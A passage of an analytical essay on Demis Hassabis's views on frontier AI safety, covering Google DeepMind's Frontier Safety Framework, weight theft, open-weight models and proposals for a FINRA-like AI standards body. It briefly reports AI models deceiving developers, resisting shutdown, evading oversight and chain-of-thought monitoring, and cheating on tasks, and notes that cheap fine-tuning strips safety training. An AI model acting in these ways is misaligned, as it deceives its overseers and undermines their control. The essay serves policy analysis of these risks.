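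Hassabis said that if a model could help a layperson make a pandemic-class bioweapon, Google DeepMind would have to fix this before releasing the model generally. Depending on the problem, the company could remove some of the training data, add guardrails, do more training on human feedback or give the model a different "constitution" (written principles for its behaviour). He said the first step was to detect the ability ahead of time, through the company's own tests or those of governments and academics.

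Hassabis committed to little in these answers. Each technique might help, but he gave no argument that all of them together would control a system smarter than people. "Ideally" leaves open whether the company would pause, and for how long. Treating a dangerous ability as a "loophole" suits risks that somebody has thought to test for, but does little about those nobody foresaw. In his defence, he admitted that he did not know what would be enough, and a precise threshold set in early 2024 might well have been wrong. But he could still have committed to a procedure, such as who had the power to halt a training run. He mentioned only that the company had internal safety councils, some of which Legg chaired.

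Competition discourages such commitments. In his Stanford talk, which McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said the laboratories were in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that takes longer to make its product safe gives an advantage to one that just releases it. Even so, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. That fits his answer about fixing problems before general release, but delaying a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than abandoning a training run.

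### The framework he promised

Patel asked whether Google DeepMind would publish a framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic had, that named the capabilities at which it would stop developing or releasing a model unless specific safeguards were in place. Hassabis told him to "watch this space". The company published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, less than three months later.

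Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. To set these levels, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

| Area | Critical capability level |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
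| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding severe expected harm |
| AI research: acceleration | Has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| AI research: automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost |

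Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close the model is to each critical level. Because a model could reach a critical level between rounds of testing, Google sets alert thresholds slightly below those levels to give itself time to respond. A model that reaches a critical level needs safeguards, such as safety training and monitoring of users' accounts. It also needs a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before release, so the framework turns Hassabis's answer about bioweapons into a procedure.

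The framework does much less about stopping development, the other half of Patel's question. For misuse, Google requires these safeguards only for external release, "not internal deployment or further development". For the AI research levels, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses, such as automating its own research, but not for further development. The one condition on continued development is adequate security for the model's weights, and Google itself judges what is adequate. If a model disobeyed its developers and lied about it, as in Hassabis's example, the framework would not require anyone to pause its training.

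Google also has some latitude over releases, because when it judges the remaining risk, it can consider whether another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, since its own release would then add little risk. But if every company did the same, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

The framework first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0, from February 2025, added deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) drew attention to Version 3.0's treatment of models that might resist being switched off.

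Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them is close to Hassabis's worry about deception. It applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically and may add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. The Anthropic experiments suggest that such monitoring would miss some of what influences a model.

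Outsiders have already accused Google of breaking a related promise. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and it published the first account of its safety tests about three weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google had signed these commitments, which called for openness about such testing, in May 2024. It said it was honouring them. Version 3.1 would not resolve a similar dispute, because it requires tests before external release but sets no deadline for publishing the results.

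A model can also behave badly without reaching any critical level. For example, it might cheat on the tasks people give it, and Google's Argon report has a section on this. A high cheating rate does not trigger a critical level, because Google's levels measure what a model can do or has been used for. Under the framework, a tendency to cheat matters mainly once a model is capable enough for Google to assess the risk of losing control of it.

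## Who should have access to powerful models, and who should govern them?

Google's safeguards work only while Google controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it, and Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing to train Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, so a thief could carry them on a portable drive.

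A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do either when a thief runs a stolen copy. The thief can also cheaply retrain the copy to stop refusing requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain Meta's largest chat model of the time until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

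### Keeping weights from hostile states

Patel asked how Google DeepMind would stop foreign agents from stealing its weights. Hassabis said Google's firewall and cloud security, with DeepMind's own protections behind them, provided "a double layer of protection". He felt "pretty good" about these defences and called them the best in the world, but said nobody could be complacent. He was also considering specially secured data centres and, perhaps within three to five years, air gaps, which cut a computer off from all outside networks. He wanted every frontier laboratory to take such steps because rogue states had a strong incentive to steal.

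Patel guessed that dozens to hundreds of researchers had access to the model weights, and asked about securing them so that no individual could take them out. Hassabis said security had to be balanced against collaboration and speed. He said that only people who needed access had it, and that outside testers such as the UK AI Safety Institute could examine a model without necessarily receiving its weights. He thought the risk to the systems of 2024 was at an early stage, and that access would need to be reconsidered as systems grew more capable.

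A company can have better defences than its competitors and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its model weights. Three months after the interview, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which provides a way to judge such defences. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery, and defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has used these levels to recommend how well developers should protect models that reach its critical capability levels.

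| Level | Attack it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack | Google DeepMind recommends it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, days, $1,000 | – |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, weeks, $10,000 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, months, $1 million | Acceleration of AI research |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Full automation of AI research |
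| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 experts, years, $1 billion | – |

These recommendations look low beside Hassabis's worry about rogue states. A model that could help people build biological weapons would get level 2, which RAND does not expect to stop a determined insider. A model that could automate AI research would get level 4, yet a powerful state might make stealing such a model its top priority. Google DeepMind has a reason not to demand level 5, which RAND thought was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to the framework, one company's security also achieves much less if its competitors do not match it.

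Air gaps would help most with models that a company has not released. A public chatbot has to send answers out, so its weights cannot sit on a completely isolated machine. Limiting how much data can leave is a partial remedy. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 2,000 days to extract two terabytes of weights. But a service that sends a billion two-kilobyte answers a day already sends out two terabytes. Its engineers would have to apply the limit to each machine separately and watch for any machine that sends too much.

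A week after the interview, US prosecutors announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, accusing him of stealing trade secrets while secretly working with technology companies in China. Ding took confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them in its data centres, but he did not take model weights. According to the indictment, for about a year from May 2022 he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

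The case counts against Hassabis's confidence, because he had stressed the firewall and Ding was already behind it. It does not show that Gemini's weights were poorly protected, since a company can guard them more closely than technical documents.

### The question he put to advocates of open weights

After discussing theft, Hassabis raised the subject of publication himself. He called his company "huge proponents" of open science and listed AlphaFold and the weather program GraphCast among the work it had published. He distinguished general-purpose models from these, asking how anyone would stop bad actors, from individuals up to rogue states, from repurposing an open model for harm. He did not know the answer, and he had not heard a compelling one from people who wanted to open everything. He asked much the same question a year later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*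 (2025), adding that agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, would be more useful but also more powerful in the wrong hands.

Google also publishes some general-purpose models. It released the first Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, a week before the interview, and Gemma 3, with up to 27 billion, in 2025. Hassabis told Patel that there had to be "some balance", and publishing small models while keeping the strongest ones closed is one way to achieve that. But he did not say how capable a model would have to be for publishing it to be too dangerous.

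Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the most direct reply five months later in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He expected governments and large companies to keep malicious individuals and small groups in check by running stronger systems on more computers. He argued that closed models offered little protection against states, because America's adversaries were good at espionage and could carry a stolen model out on a thumb drive. He concluded that closing the models would mainly deprive universities, start-ups and friendly countries of them.

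The argument about states is stronger than the one about individuals, and Hassabis's own worry about theft supports it. If a hostile government can steal the weights anyway, keeping them closed adds less safety than it seems to. But an attempted theft may fail, and publishing the weights also gives them to groups that could never have stolen them. The argument about individuals depends on the kind of attack. A defender with a better model may find and fix a software flaw before an attacker uses it, but a better model helps less against a new virus, because a vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured while people are falling ill.

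Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues defended open models more cautiously in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a web search. They found too little research to establish that risk for most kinds of misuse. Their approach makes part of Hassabis's question testable. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than the company's closed o3 model. A developer has to repeat such a test for each new model, and cannot recall the weights if the test missed something.

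Zuckerberg has since become more guarded, writing in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. But by 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were only some months behind the leading closed ones. If American companies keep their weights closed, dangerous abilities may spread more slowly, but an open model from elsewhere can still catch up. Any answer to Hassabis's question therefore has to be acceptable to Chinese developers too, which makes it partly a matter of international agreement.

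### From the United Nations to a CERN for AI

Patel asked whether a private company would still control superhuman AI and how it should be governed. Hassabis said the technology was much bigger than any one company or even the industry. He said governments, academics and civil society should help decide what to use it for, ideally with a discussion "at sort of the UN level". He praised the AI safety summit that Britain had hosted in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that addressed the risks but did not commit them to any particular test or limit.

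Hassabis listed who should take part, but he did not say who would make the final decision if governments and companies disagreed, or what would happen to a country that refused to join. He had been more specific in October 2023, when he told The Guardian that the world could begin with scientific reports like those of the UN's climate panel. Later it might add a research body like CERN for AI safety, and perhaps an auditor like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

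He returned to the idea in February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, and this time called for a CERN for AGI. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. He proposed an international project to conduct the most advanced research, an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a supervisory body with many member countries. One shared project would reduce the pressure to race. But Google and its competitors would have to give up at least some control over their most valuable work, and Hassabis did not explain what would persuade them or their governments to agree.

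By 2026 the United States openly opposed such arrangements. At the AI summit in Delhi that February, Hassabis asked for "smart regulation" of "the real risks", according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Many leaders there wanted more global governance, but the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "bureaucracies and centralised control". In May, Hassabis argued for increasing international coordination over the next five to ten years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). He was then forecasting AGI for about 2030, so much of that period would follow AGI's arrival.

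### The July 2026 proposal

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before Google announced his change of role, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it he proposed an institution that the United States could start alone, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's member firms fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

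The new standards body would decide which models count as "frontier" by their scores on a set of benchmarks. Any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab", whether the model was open or closed and whatever country it came from. Models below the threshold, for instance those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. The AI industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open source.

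At first, laboratories would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. The body would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check that people could read the model's reasoning. Once the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market.

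Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter. The laboratories would help write the first ones, but later the body should write its own and keep them secret. Otherwise a developer could train a model to do well on the test questions without making it any safer.

Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported in June that President Trump had already asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, so Hassabis's 30-day review was not new. Hassabis added a permanent body and a route from voluntary to compulsory tests. Both schemes set a maximum of 30 days, so a company could take part and still leave very little time for the assessment.

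The body's greatest power would be to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasized this power. A coordinated slowdown would ease the competitive pressure that discourages any laboratory from pausing alone. Public supervision could also reduce the antitrust risk that competitors face if they agree among themselves to hold back. But the essay leaves open who would judge that a slowdown was necessary and whether a laboratory could refuse. Without a slowdown, the body would mostly examine models that developers had already trained and perhaps used internally for months.

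Other countries have a small part in the plan. Hassabis hoped the American system would be a starting point for international standards, and that other governments would then agree on the worst risks. Foreign companies would have a real incentive to comply, because they would have to pass the tests to sell a frontier model in the United States. But the essay does not propose giving foreign governments a vote, and a US market rule would not stop people elsewhere from downloading an open Chinese model. The plan is far less international than the UN discussion he wanted in 2024, but it would be much easier to start.

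### Objections to the design

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, examined the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but its success would depend on design choices Hassabis had left open.

Their first concern was funding, which they compared to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. They noted that although FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, the public members' interests can shift over time. They wanted industry money to pay for shared testing equipment, and only neutral money to pay for defining what "safe" means. That would address the worst conflict of interest,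 but it would require finding a neutral source of funding.

Secrecy would be harder to maintain than in finance. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and the body would have access to unreleased models from every leading laboratory. The paper predicted that the body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It could therefore make theft easier unless its security was at least as good as the laboratories'. Testing models on the developers' machines would reduce this risk but make the testers more dependent on the companies.

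That dependence was already a problem. Each company decided whether to give outside testers access, and granted it under confidentiality agreements, one release at a time. Most people with the right skills worked in the industry. The science was also unsettled. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, test results often come without a stated margin of error, and a certificate describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. Updating the benchmarks regularly, as Hassabis suggested, would help with the first of these problems, but not with a model that changes after it has passed.

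The authors also doubted that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. They warned that the American public would not trust tests that covered what companies and security agencies feared but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's essay raises such economic and social questions but leaves them to society as a whole. A technical body can reasonably leave them out, as long as another institution takes them up.

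A FINRA for AI also raised a constitutional difficulty, the subject of a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). American courts have generally allowed private organisations to help regulate an industry only under a government agency's supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need a similar public supervisor, but the United States had no equivalent of the SEC for AI.

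### What became of the proposal

The government took an interest almost immediately. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with input from the industry. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

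The companies then went ahead themselves. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the planned organisation's name. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

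Dropping the government removed an essential part of Hassabis's design. FINRA answers to a public agency that can overrule it, while companies that create a private body can weaken its rules or leave. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) similarly concludes from finance that such organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

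The White House partly reversed course in the autumn. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, agreed to an accord on internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight by company boards. It also encouraged the companies to meet regularly and set standards. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Its leader, Jay Clayton, had overseen FINRA as chair of the SEC. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen expected Clayton to implicitly allow the companies to regulate themselves, with voluntary guidance from the task force. He recommended adding hospitals, banks and public-interest groups as members, and letting allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute take part.

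By December 2026, both the industry and the White House supported the voluntary part of Hassabis's proposal. No law or executive order backed the compulsory part, which would require a frontier model to pass the tests before its release in the United States.

Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal in October that regulating a technology nobody yet fully understood would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong rules were worse than none, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). 程 read this as a lack of enthusiasm for the bills governments were hurrying to produce.

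The warning is compatible with his July essay, which would make tests compulsory only after they had been shown to work. But the essay also called for urgent action and described a race in which progress was "outpacing our understanding". If understanding keeps falling behind, waiting for it could mean waiting until after AGI, which he now expected in two to three years. Bad rules can do harm, for example by locking in a useless test or shutting out small competitors, but lawmakers can repeal them later, while nobody can take back stolen or published weights.
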